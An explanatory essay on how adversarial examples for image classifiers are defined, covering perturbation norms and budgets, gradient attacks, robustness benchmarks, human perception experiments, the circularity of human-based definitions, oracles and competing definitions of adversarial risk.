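# Human perception in the definition of adversarial examples

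## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and tests of human vision

An adversarial example is an input that someone has made or chosen so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by tiny amounts. The picture looks the same to a person, but a program that used to label it correctly now mislabels it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term.

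People appear in that description twice, as viewers who notice nothing and as judges of what the picture shows. It is harder than it looks to tell which parts of the description are definitions and which are experimental findings. Separating them requires concepts from machine learning and the psychology of vision.

### How an attack finds its perturbation

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier takes each image as a sequence of numbers. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. ImageNet, the other standard collection, has larger photographs and usually 1,000 classes.

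The classifier is nearly always a neural network. Each unit in the network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed function (Petersen and Zech, 2025, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*). To find good weights, the trainer defines a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The trainer then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Training repeats these steps many thousands of times.

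An attack turns this calculation around. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker computes how the loss would change if each pixel value moved, then pushes the pixels uphill. The difference between the changed picture and the original is the perturbation. In the simplest version, the "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the perturbation η is

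η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ J lists the slope of the loss for each pixel value, and the sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. So every pixel value moves by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such small steps to the large number of pixels. If a unit has n inputs whose weights have an average magnitude of m, and every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the weighted sum shifts by ε·m·n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight of 0.01 and a step of 1/255 of the full range, a typical value contributes only about 0.00004, but the total shift is about 5.9. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less, because its positive and negative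 contributions mostly cancel. The argument is exact only for linear models. For deep networks it is a hypothesis, and Goodfellow and colleagues count the success of their fast method as evidence for it.

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on images of handwritten digits. When they added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation reduced its accuracy to zero.

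The best-known adversarial example comes from the 2014 paper. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, recognised a photograph of a panda but labelled it a gibbon after the image was altered by one step of the fast gradient sign method. The step was ε = 0.007 on GoogLeNet's own input scale, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, put the step at less than one grey level in 255 and point out that it is therefore too small for a standard 8-bit PNG file to store. This is why the panda's perturbation is invisible.

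Stronger attacks take many steps. Projected gradient descent repeatedly changes the picture slightly in a direction that increases the model's loss, and brings it back within the permitted distance from the original if it exceeds that limit. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier chosen a wrong label instead and searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce it. In their best-known demonstration, the wrong label was "ostrich" for every picture.

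### Norms and budgets

Finding the "smallest" perturbation requires a measure of size, usually an Lp norm computed from the changes to individual pixels. L0 is the number of values that changed. It is commonly called a norm, though strictly it isn't one, because doubling a perturbation does not double the count. L2 is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest absolute change to any single value.

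Take a grey image of four pixels with values 100, 150, 200 and 50, and change it to 103, 150, 196 and 50. The perturbation is (3, 0, −4, 0). Two values changed, so L0 is 2. L2 is √(9 + 0 + 16 + 0) = 5. The largest change is 4, so L∞ is 4. Two other perturbations of the same image show how differently the measures behave:

| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4, 0) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
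| (4, −4, 4, −4) | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| (8, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The perturbations in the top two rows are equally large under L∞, those in the bottom two are equally large under L2, and the one in the last row is the smallest under L0. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to the range 0 to 1, so an L∞ of 4 grey levels becomes 4/255, or about 0.016.

A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation that an attacker may use under the chosen measure. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark with a leaderboard, set the L∞ budgets that most of the field now uses, which are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. An attacker may thus change every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture at once, each by up to eight levels in either direction. The benchmark also has an L2 track for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5. A perturbation that changes all 3,072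 values by the full 8/255 has an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. But the L2 budget allows an attacker to change a single colour value by 127 levels if the others stay the same.

A larger ε fools the model more often but is easier for a person to detect, a trade-off that the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes for the fast gradient sign method. Croce and colleagues took their ε values from earlier work, and their criterion is that the true label should stay the same for every ordinary input within the budget. A change can meet this criterion and still be plain to see, so how visible the standard budgets are to people has to be measured. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls the CIFAR-10 budget unrealistically strong because even simple detection software catches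 nearly all the altered images.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The main defence is to train on the attacks. In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the network as it currently stands, adds the resulting pictures to the training material with their original labels, updates the weights, and attacks again. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, credits Madry and colleagues with the standard formulation, in which the weights θ solve

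min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ within the budget of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part of the formula is a search for the worst perturbation δ, and the outer part is a search for weights that perform well despite it. The label y is copied from x, and no person checks that x + δ still shows what x showed. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that this copying is a heuristic that replaces the human labeller. Their early version of the method cut one network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

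Robust accuracy measures how well such defences work. Ideally, it is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation in the budget. This can't be computed for a network of realistic size, so in practice researchers report the share that the classifier gets right under the strongest attack tried. That figure is an upper bound because a better attack might lower it, and a weak attack makes the defence look better than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addressed this problem with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth uses repeated queries to the model instead of gradients.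 Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published defences and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had claimed in all but two cases. For 13 models, it fell by more than 10%.

An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but 0.00% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues gets 87.14% of clean images right and 44.04% under the same attack. In a survey of the leaderboard, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the best CIFAR-10 entry had 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, and the best ImageNet entry had 78.80% and 62.12%. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so better models may exist elsewhere.

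### How to test what a person sees

Asking people "can you see a change?" is a poor test because some say yes on a hunch and others only when they are certain, so their answers depend on their caution as well as their eyesight. Vision researchers often use forced choice instead. The experimenter shows an original and an altered picture, and the person has to pick the altered one, guessing if necessary. Someone who sees no difference will be right half the time, which is the chance level for two alternatives (with four, it would be a quarter).

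The experimenter then repeats this with perturbations of different sizes. The share of right answers rises from 50% towards 100% as the perturbation grows, and the detection threshold is the size at which that share reaches a rate fixed beforehand, often 75%. "Imperceptible" then means below the detection threshold for a stated observer, task and viewing condition. A person may still see something of an imperceptible change. If they pick it out 65% of the time, it falls below a 75% threshold, but they are doing better than guessing. The number of trials also matters, because someone who only guesses will get at least 12 out of 20 right about a quarter of the time, but at least 60 out of 100 only about 3% of the time.

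Thresholds also vary with viewing distance, screen brightness and exposure time. They depend on where the change falls too, because the eye resolves much less detail away from the centre of gaze. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, 38 people sat 61 cm from a screen in a dim room and fixed their eyes on a cross. A picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns for 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called masks, are meant to stop the visual system from processing the picture after it disappears. The person then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

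The experiment limited people's time because with unlimited time they make almost no mistakes on clear photographs, so a small effect of the perturbation would not show up in their scores. Short exposure also leaves the brain less time for feedback between its visual areas, and the networks under study lack such feedback.

### Noticing and naming

The buttons in that experiment were labelled "cat" and "dog", so participants named the object rather than judging whether the image had been altered. The word "perceive" covers both tasks, which makes it easy to confuse noticing a change with naming a different object.

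People can notice a perturbation and still give the image the same name. With the panda, they neither notice a change nor name a different animal. Elsayed and colleagues used a much larger perturbation, 32 levels out of 255, chosen so that people could notice it on the screen but would still name the right animal if given time. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed handwritten digits by up to a quarter of the full range from black to white, and report that people read the results without difficulty. These perturbations are label-preserving, meaning that the correct label stays the same whether or not anyone notices the change. Who or what determines the correct label is a separate question. If a few added strokes turn a 3 into an 8, the viewer notices a change and also names a different digit. Whether a person can ever give a different name without noticing any change is an empirical question.

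Writers on adversarial examples often switch between asking whether a perturbation changes the label a person would give an image and asking whether a person can see the perturbation. Croce and colleagues set their budgets by the label, but elsewhere in the same paper they contrast everyday image corruptions with Lp perturbations by saying that the corruptions "are not imperceptible". Szegedy and colleagues called their perturbations imperceptible, and they expected a network to withstand small ones because a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image".

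Later informal definitions still rely on a human viewer, either to notice the perturbation or to classify the input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes two inputs so alike that they seem identical to the human eye. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) describes attackers perturbing inputs "often in ways that are imperceptible to humans". *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) instead uses human classification, describing cases where the network's label changes "while a human would still classify the input as belonging to the same class". *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) equates the two criteria, describing the interesting cases as those that "can confuse a model but not a human (i.e., imperceptible perturbations)".

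## The circularity argument, premise by premise

Some definitions give people both roles, viewer and judge. With such a definition, one can prove that people have no adversarial examples without testing anyone. The proof has three premises:

1. A changed input counts as adversarial only if people notice no change.
2. The correct answer is the one people give.
3. People who notice no change give the same answer as before.

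Therefore people have no adversarial examples.

We can check that this follows by trying to build a counterexample. An attacker alters a photograph of a cat, hoping that a person will call it a dog. The altered photograph counts as an adversarial example only if the person notices no change (premise 1). A person who notices no change still answers "cat" (premise 3), which is correct because it is what people say (premise 2). The person has made no mistake, so the attack fails, and it would fail with any other picture for the same reason.

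Writers seldom set out all three premises together, but Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, build the first two into a formal definition. They study "unrestricted" attacks, which recolour or retexture a picture instead of keeping to a pixel budget. Their definition compares an original x with an altered picture x′. Human annotators must most often choose the same label for both. They must also rate the altered picture as looking no more modified than ordinary pictures from the same source, within a small tolerance. Finally, the model f must get the altered picture wrong:

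f(x′) ≠ arg max_y P_H(y | x′)

P_H(y | x′) is the probability that an annotator gives x′ the label y, so the right-hand side is the most common human answer. If people take the model's place and f(x′) is also the most common human answer, the condition requires that answer to differ from itself, so no picture can meet it, whatever labels the annotators give.

### Two circles

That contradiction comes from premise 2 alone. If the correct answer is by definition the one people give, then people are right about every picture, however large the change to it and whether or not they notice the change. Under this definition, if an attacker adds strokes to a 3 and everyone reads an 8, the picture now shows an 8. If nobody can find the moth in a photograph of a moth on bark, the correct label is "bark". We call this the labelling circle.

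Premises 1 and 3 create a separate circularity, based on perception, even if the correct labels don't come from people. Suppose a laboratory test determines what every picture shows, and an alteration makes a person switch from the right answer to a wrong one. Premise 3 implies that the person noticed the alteration, so premise 1 rules it out as an adversarial example. The only extra assumption is that the alteration doesn't change the correct answer.

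The perceptual circle is easier to break. Premise 3 looks like a claim about human vision, which an experiment could refute by showing that people sometimes switch answers without noticing a change. Elsayed and colleagues state the circle in a form that no experiment could refute. They write that changing a person's classification "would constitute a change in what the human perceives". That is true of what the person takes the picture to show. But someone who sees only the altered picture can see a dog without realizing that anyone has tampered with it. Premise 3 is irrefutable by experiment only if "noticing a change" means "seeing something different", and in that case it is almost a tautology.

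Papers can also present the premises as if they were observations. *Incorporating Hidden Layer representation into Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2020) reports that when people identify clean or disturbed images "the answer is always unique", and that an attacker cannot change "the objective reality", by which people understand the world. If both claims held for every picture, people could never misidentify one.

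### Who objected

Elsayed and colleagues wanted to find out whether images designed to fool machines would also mislead people in a hurry. Either circular definition would have made the answer no before they ran the experiment. They define adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a mistake, and they open their paper by rejecting two common misunderstandings, that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition and that they are inputs on which a model differs from human judgment. Their example of a mistake that doesn't depend on people is a test of whether a number is prime, where arithmetic determines the right answer even though people in a hurry would probably do badly.

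Co-author Ian Goodfellow put the point more strongly in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), the written version of a lecture from the same year. He measures adversarial examples against "some absolute standard of correct behavior". Human labellers may be the best approximation to that standard for object recognition, he argues, but they do not define it, since people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. He says he coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the 2013 paper, and so feels "somewhat within my rights to push a definition", though he grants that the field has no agreed one.

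One of Goodfellow's own examples shows what an absolute standard could look like. He photographed an apple in a mesh bag with his phone, and a leading vision model gave the picture a single tag, "material". His family could tell it was fruit and their top guess was apple, but they weren't sure. Goodfellow knew what was in the bag, so the right answer didn't depend on what anybody saw in the picture. Similarly, many people can't name a dhole, a wild dog that is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but that doesn't change the correct label for a photograph of one.

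In *Adversarial Gain*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018) respond to Elsayed and colleagues. They agree that an adversarial example need not escape notice, but point out that human perception still enters through the oracle, the source of the labels treated as correct. The labels in image collections record what people perceived "rather than some verified ground truth". Their appendix of earlier definitions includes an example of each kind of circularity. Kuleshov and colleagues require inputs that are "undetectable by humans", while Samanta and Mehta require inputs that people would assign to one class and the model to another.

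Goodfellow had conceded most of this when he called human labels an approximation, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. If human labels only approximate the truth, people can be wrong about a picture. But an experiment that scores people only against human labels cannot reveal an error that the whole group makes.

Henderson and colleagues' own proposal, adversarial gain, initially avoids the word "mistake". It is the change in a system's output divided by the change in its input. To decide which values are suspicious, they use the ratio for ordinary pairs of inputs as a baseline. For a program that summarises news text, ordinary pairs averaged 2.17 and attacked inputs 134.62. In principle, one could measure people the same way, without an oracle. But the result depends heavily on how one measures the two changes, and a high ratio is only a sign that something has probably gone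 wrong. It can also be correct, because the classification of a sentence on the border between praise and complaint should flip when someone changes one word.

### Four ways out and what they cost

Goodfellow and Elsayed's group prefer to define adversarial examples by the mistake the attacker intends. The attacker must aim to cause a mistake but need not succeed. Goodfellow argues that if only successful attacks counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Under this definition, asking whether people have adversarial examples becomes asking how often attempts to mislead them work, which experiments can measure.

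This makes the definition broader. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) says that the notion isn't specific to machine learning and lists camouflage, disguises, smoke and mirrors among the things that deceive human eyes. If those count, people obviously have adversarial examples, and the answer is as trivial as before, except that it is now yes. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) objects to this loose usage. It argues that hard pictures, ambiguous pictures and visual illusions all cause errors, but that an illusion needs a special arrangement of shapes or viewing angle. Attacks on networks are alarming, it says, because they work on arbitrary pictures.

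The definition also needs a standard of correctness that doesn't come from people. Arithmetic supplies one for prime numbers, and a malicious program is still malicious however well someone disguises it. It is hard to say what the standard would be for a perturbed photograph. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that a perturbed image probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any real scene, and they find it "philosophically difficult" to say what class it really belongs to.

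Wichmann and Geirhos define adversarial examples for people by a fixed norm budget, exactly as for machines. The attacker starts with an image that a person classifies correctly and looks for a perturbation within the budget that makes the person give a different answer, or a particular answer chosen beforehand. The person may notice the change, so this definition does not need premise 1. In their test case, a photograph of bananas, an attack with an L∞ budget of 0.01 (about two and a half grey levels out of 255) made a standard network classify the bananas as a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no perturbation of that size will make a person see a crocodile.

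Wichmann and Geirhos regard human adversarial examples of this kind as "exceedingly unlikely" but say that the answer is, strictly speaking, unknown. The usual attacks need gradients, which human vision doesn't provide, and people's answers vary from one trial to the next and depend on what they saw before. Wichmann and Geirhos say they would be proved wrong if, at the same perturbation budget, an image fooled people who were choosing between "banana" and "crocodile" and looked straight at it for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. This is the cleanest way out of the perceptual circle because it makes the claim falsifiable.

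The definition now depends on the choice of ε. With a large enough budget, as Wichmann and Geirhos point out, the attacker can replace the bananas with a crocodile. With a budget below one grey level, an ordinary screen may show no difference at all. Someone has to choose a value in between, and the usual reasons for choosing it again involve human judgement. If ε is kept small so that people won't notice the change, the definition relies on premise 1 again. Goodfellow calls that reason for a small ε a "common misconception". He describes the norm budget as a "toy game" for basic research, in which each attacked image keeps its original label so that nobody has to be paid to label it, and he says ε should be as large as possible without changing the class. But someone still has to judge whether the class has changed.

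His figures for handwritten digits show that this judgment also affects the choice of norm. Under L2, the closest pair of different digits he found, a 4 and a 9, is 2.83 apart, while a 4 covered in random noise is 4.8 from the clean version. Someone has to look at the noisy picture to know that it is still a 4. An L2 budget large enough to include the noise would also let an attacker swap one digit for another. Under L∞, the noisy 4 is only 0.3 from the clean version and the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart, so a budget between the two works for these examples.

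Elsayed and colleagues keep the label that people gave the picture before the attack and count any different answer as wrong. They accept premise 2 for original pictures but not for altered ones, so a person who calls the altered picture of a cat a dog has made a mistake.

This requires assuming that the perturbation hasn't changed what the picture really shows. If it had turned a 3 into a genuine 8, anyone who correctly read the result as an 8 would count as fooled. The assumption is plausible for a change of one or two grey levels in a clear photograph, but much less so for inputs that start near a boundary. Henderson and colleagues cite a survey by Jia and Liang in which people sometimes changed their answers when reading-comprehension passages were altered.

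The rule also favours one of two pictures that may differ very little. Distance is symmetric, so if the altered picture lies within ε of the original, the original also lies within ε of the altered picture. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) asks whether the original should then count as adversarial relative to the altered picture, and keeps the usual definition despite the ambiguity. The rule favours the original because it came from a camera and the altered picture came from attack software, but a viewer who sees only the altered picture cannot know this.

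Elsayed and colleagues ask whether they fooled their participants or changed the true class of the images. They rely on the judgment of people with unlimited time, who generally still see the original animal. They checked one spider picture, which hurried viewers often took for a snake, by emailing participants after the experiment, and 13 replied. Under this standard a hurried viewer can be wrong, because an unhurried viewer supplies the correct answer.

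This covers very few of the cases people care about. Wichmann and Geirhos note that the hurried participants chose between similar classes, such as dog and cat, and got only about 75% right, so we can infer little from the result about someone looking at a clear picture of a banana. The unhurried viewer is also now right by definition. Elsayed and colleagues accept this limit, and write that anyone who wants to fool people who have all the time they need will have to find "a better ground truth signal than visual labeling by humans". A ruler could provide that signal for an illusion about length, but we have no comparable instrument for deciding whether a perturbed photograph shows a cat or a dog.

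### What the circles leave untouched

Circular definitions determine what would count as a human adversarial example, but the existence of adversarial examples for machines is an experimental finding. Szegedy and colleagues expected networks to withstand small perturbations, but found adversarial examples for every network they studied and, in their words, "for each sample". They selected the ostrich pictures they published at random. A large share of the examples also fooled networks trained on entirely separate data.

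Premise 1 doesn't build this result into the definition either. Requiring an unnoticed change makes the attacker's job harder, since it rules out every attack that people can see, and the networks failed anyway. A network that gave the same answers as people on all these pictures would have had no adversarial examples under the same definition.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) try to explain why there are so many adversarial examples. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network was over 90% confident that the image belonged to a given class, such as cat. They then estimated in how many independent directions such images vary. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The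 region containing these images extends in nearly every direction and so passes close to almost any picture. As a result, a small change to a picture of a truck can make the network confident that it shows a cat. Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions tended to have higher robust accuracy, as this explanation predicts.

The human half of the comparison is weaker. Photographs from a data set cover only a small part of what people would call a cat, which also includes drawings, recoloured cats and cats seen through heavy noise. Salvatore and colleagues also hedge, writing that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, "or at least the perturbations that fool neural ...". The claim about perturbations is much easier to support, because nobody has been able to search for perturbations against a person the way attackers search against a network.

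### A colour-blind observer and two people who disagree

All three premises refer to "people" as if everyone saw the same thing. Suppose someone prints a 3 in dots that everybody can tell from the background. An attacker then recolours some of the background dots so that most viewers see the 3 as an 8, using a colour that a red-green colour-blind viewer can't tell from the old one. That viewer notices no change and still answers "3", which is now wrong if the majority's answer is the correct one.

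Premises 1 and 3 both hold for this viewer, but the viewer can still be wrong, because the change altered the correct answer without altering the viewer's answer. The argument would work if each viewer's own answer counted as correct for that viewer, but then the same picture would correctly be both a 3 and an 8, and either label would be defensible for a machine.

In practice, researchers avoid the problem by choosing who takes part. Fazlija and colleagues require participants to pass a five-image colour-vision test, because they expect colour-blind people to overestimate how well most of these attacks are hidden. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, also admitted only people who reported no colour-vision deficiency. Both are sensible ways to get clean measurements, but they also mean that a selected group sets the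 labels, and anyone outside that group can be wrong by its standard.

People with normal colour vision disagree too. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes an adversarial example as an input on which a model and an oracle disagree. If two models label the same picture differently, at least one must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the correct label. The same reasoning applies to two people, as long as the picture has exactly one correct label. Fazlija and colleagues include that condition in their definition because, without it, an attacker could claim success just by moving a model from one acceptable label to another.

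The condition rules out some well-known cases. Henderson and colleagues mention "the dress", a photograph of a striped dress that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold. One group is mistaken if the question is what colour the cloth was, but if the question is what colour the dress looks, neither group is mistaken and premise 2 gives two correct answers.

Researchers can also produce such disagreements on purpose. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses networks to generate pictures near the border between two classes, such as 3 and 7, to study how people's answers vary. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels with no time limit. On average, two participants agreed 81.3% of the time, while 17 other robust classifiers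 agreed with participants 67.3% of the time. An individual's choice matched the majority view of the other participants in 85.0% to 86.8% of cases. So if the majority supplies the correct label, a single unhurried person with normal colour vision got about one in seven of these pictures wrong. The pictures were unusually hard because the software had searched for images that split the classifiers, and the error rate for ordinary photographs would be much lower.

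## Who decides the right answer: the oracle in formal definitions

An attack produces pictures that nobody has labelled, so we need a source of correct labels to tell whether a classifier has made a mistake. In formal definitions, this source is the oracle, a function that returns a label for every possible input. If h is the classifier and c is the oracle, then h(x) is the model's label for a picture x and c(x) is the correct label.

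### Oracles on paper

Most early definitions asked only for two inputs that lie close together and get different labels from the model. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, objected that this overlooks the oracle. They define an oracle as a process that generates the correct labels for one particular task, and they assume that it has finite knowledge and no noise. For pictures, they write, it is often a group of human annotators. They model the annotators as working in two steps: a function g extracts features from the picture, and a simple rule then picks a label from those features. An altered picture x′ is an adversarial example for x if

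- h(x) ≠ h(x′),
- d(g(x), g(x′)) < δ, and
- c(x) = c(x′).

The distance d compares the features that the annotators use, so it can ignore pixels that they ignore, such as the background of a handwritten 0. People are again both viewers and judges, and the labelling is again circular. If a person takes the model's place, h and c are the same function, so no picture can meet both the first and third conditions.

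The textbook by Petersen and Zech calls the oracle a "ground-truth classifier" and interprets it as how a human would classify the data. In their example the label is 1 for a panda and −1 for a wombat. A third label, 0, covers pictures that show neither, such as pure noise. An altered picture x′ is an adversarial example for x if it lies within a distance δ of x under a chosen norm and

c(x)·c(x′) > 0, h(x) = c(x) and h(x′) ≠ c(x′).

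The product is positive only if both pictures have the same label and that label isn't 0. The model must also classify the original correctly. Wang and colleagues state this requirement in their text but leave it out of their formula, so the formula also counts a change that corrects a wrong answer.

Petersen and Zech stress that the oracle has to label pictures that no camera would produce. The panda with added noise is not a photograph, but a person would still call it a panda, so its label is 1. These labels matter because a model can be right about every picture that could occur in the data and still have adversarial examples. Suppose all the data lie on a horizontal line, and the oracle labels every point to the right of zero positive, including points above and below the line. A classifier whose boundary crosses the line at zero at a very shallow angle gets every data point right, but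 a small step up or down still carries a point across that boundary. Whether the new answer is a mistake depends entirely on how the oracle labels points off the line, where there are no data.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) likewise give their oracle a "garbage class" (⊥) for inputs that people consider impossible to label. They start from the broadest definition, under which an adversarial example is any input that someone has created so that h(x′) ≠ c(x′). Taken literally, this would make every picture of static an adversarial example for a digit classifier, since the classifier must output a digit and the oracle assigns ⊥. They avoid the problem by requiring the classifier to agree with the oracle only where the oracle assigns a real class.

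### Why a norm ball replaced the oracle

The broad definition covers exactly what a defender cares about, but Tramèr and colleagues report that it has "proven difficult to work with" because it depends on the oracle. Formally the oracle is a function, but in practice it is a group of people, who can't be asked about every point. If no pixel value in an image is close to black or white, the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows 17 options for each of the image's 3,072 values, so the number of possible images around that one original has about 3,780 digits.

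Labelling only the pictures that an attack visits is also slow. Professional raters in *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) took 5.6 seconds on average to check whether a given label applied to a picture. An attack that takes 100 steps on each of 10,000 pictures visits a million pictures, and at that rate one person would need about 1,560 hours to judge each once.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest that keeps the broad definition by using human judges as the oracle. Attackers may submit any picture, and a defending model has to answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain. An attack succeeds if all the judges agree that the picture is unambiguously one of the two and the model confidently gives the other. Because people have to check every submission, the rules limit each team to ten attacks a day. Defenders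 may appeal if they disagree with the judges.

Most researchers took the easier route of assuming that every picture within a budget ε keeps the original's label, which Goodfellow calls a toy game. The set of permitted pictures is called a norm ball because, under the L2 norm, it is a ball around the original. Within it, researchers can use c(x) in place of the unknown c(x′), so software can run and score an attack without asking people for labels. Henderson and colleagues give the same explanation for distance limits in research on text, where it is even harder to guarantee that a small edit preserves the meaning. The assumption can fail for images too, since some perturbations within published budgets change the label that people give.

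A better measure of distance could make the assumption safer, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. With such a distance, one could classify digits using ten labelled pictures, one per digit, by giving each new picture the label of the nearest of the ten.

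### Three definitions of adversarial risk

Adversarial risk is the probability that an attacker with budget ε succeeds on a randomly drawn input. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that researchers have no universally agreed definition of it. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the common versions by what they compare the model's answer h(x′) with:

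- **Prediction change:** Pr[ there is an x′ within ε of x with h(x′) ≠ h(x) ]
- **Corrupted instance:** Pr[ there is an x′ within ε of x with h(x′) ≠ c(x) ]
- **Error region:** Pr[ there is an x′ within ε of x with h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ]

The prediction-change definition ignores the oracle, so a model that labels every image "cat" has zero risk. The corrupted-instance definition treats x′ as a damaged copy of x and requires the model to recover the label of x. Robust accuracy on RobustBench and the usual formula for adversarial training both work this way. The more recent *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) still applies a penalty whenever an attacker can push a point into the opposite class. Only the error-region definition compares the model's prediction on x′ with the correct label for x′ itself, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default for that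 reason.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the three can differ. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The oracle labels an input "low" if it is below 0.5 and "high" otherwise. The attacker may move an input by up to 0.05.

If an attacker moves an input from 0.48 to 0.52, a classifier identical to the oracle changes its answer from "low" to "high". The attack succeeds under the prediction-change definition because the answer changed, and under the corrupted-instance definition because "high" is the wrong label for 0.48. But the classifier has made no error, since 0.52 really is high. The same holds for every input between 0.45 and 0.55, a tenth of the total.

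If the classifier's boundary moves to 0.52, it mislabels inputs between 0.50 and 0.52. The attacker can move any input between 0.45 and 0.57 into this region, so the error-region risk is 0.12. The prediction-change risk stays at 0.10, because the attacker can move inputs between 0.47 and 0.57 across the classifier's boundary. The corrupted-instance risk is also 0.10, because the attacker can make the classifier answer "high" for low inputs above 0.47, which contribute 0.03, and "low" for high inputs below 0.57, which contribute 0.07.

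| Definition | Oracle's boundary (0.50) | Shifted boundary (0.52) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Corrupted instance | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Error region | 0 | 0.12 |

Two of the definitions do not distinguish the perfect classifier from the flawed one. No classifier here can have a corrupted-instance risk below 0.10, because the attacker can move any input between 0.40 and 0.50, and the input 0.1 above it, to the point halfway between them. The classifier gives a single answer at that point, which is wrong for one of the two inputs. Every boundary from 0.45 to 0.55 reaches this minimum, so minimizing the risk does not single out the oracle's own boundary.

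The correct classifier, with its boundary at 0.5, can even have a higher corrupted-instance risk than an incorrect one. If inputs just below 0.5 are more common than inputs just above it, the classifier with the lowest corrupted-instance risk has its boundary at 0.55, and it misclassifies every input between 0.50 and 0.55 even with no attacker present. Results that show a conflict between accuracy and robustness can arise in this way.

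### What happens to human perfection

If people take the classifier's place and their answers also define c, their risk under the error-region definition is zero for every ε. Diochnos and colleagues state the general result that a classifier identical to the oracle has infinite robustness. Under the other two definitions, the same people have a risk of 0.10 in the example, so their perfect result depends on the choice of definition.

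The 0.10 isn't evidence that people are fallible either, because it includes only cases where the input changed class and people correctly changed their answer. Elsayed and colleagues used the corrupted-instance definition, which keeps the original label, for their time-limited viewers.

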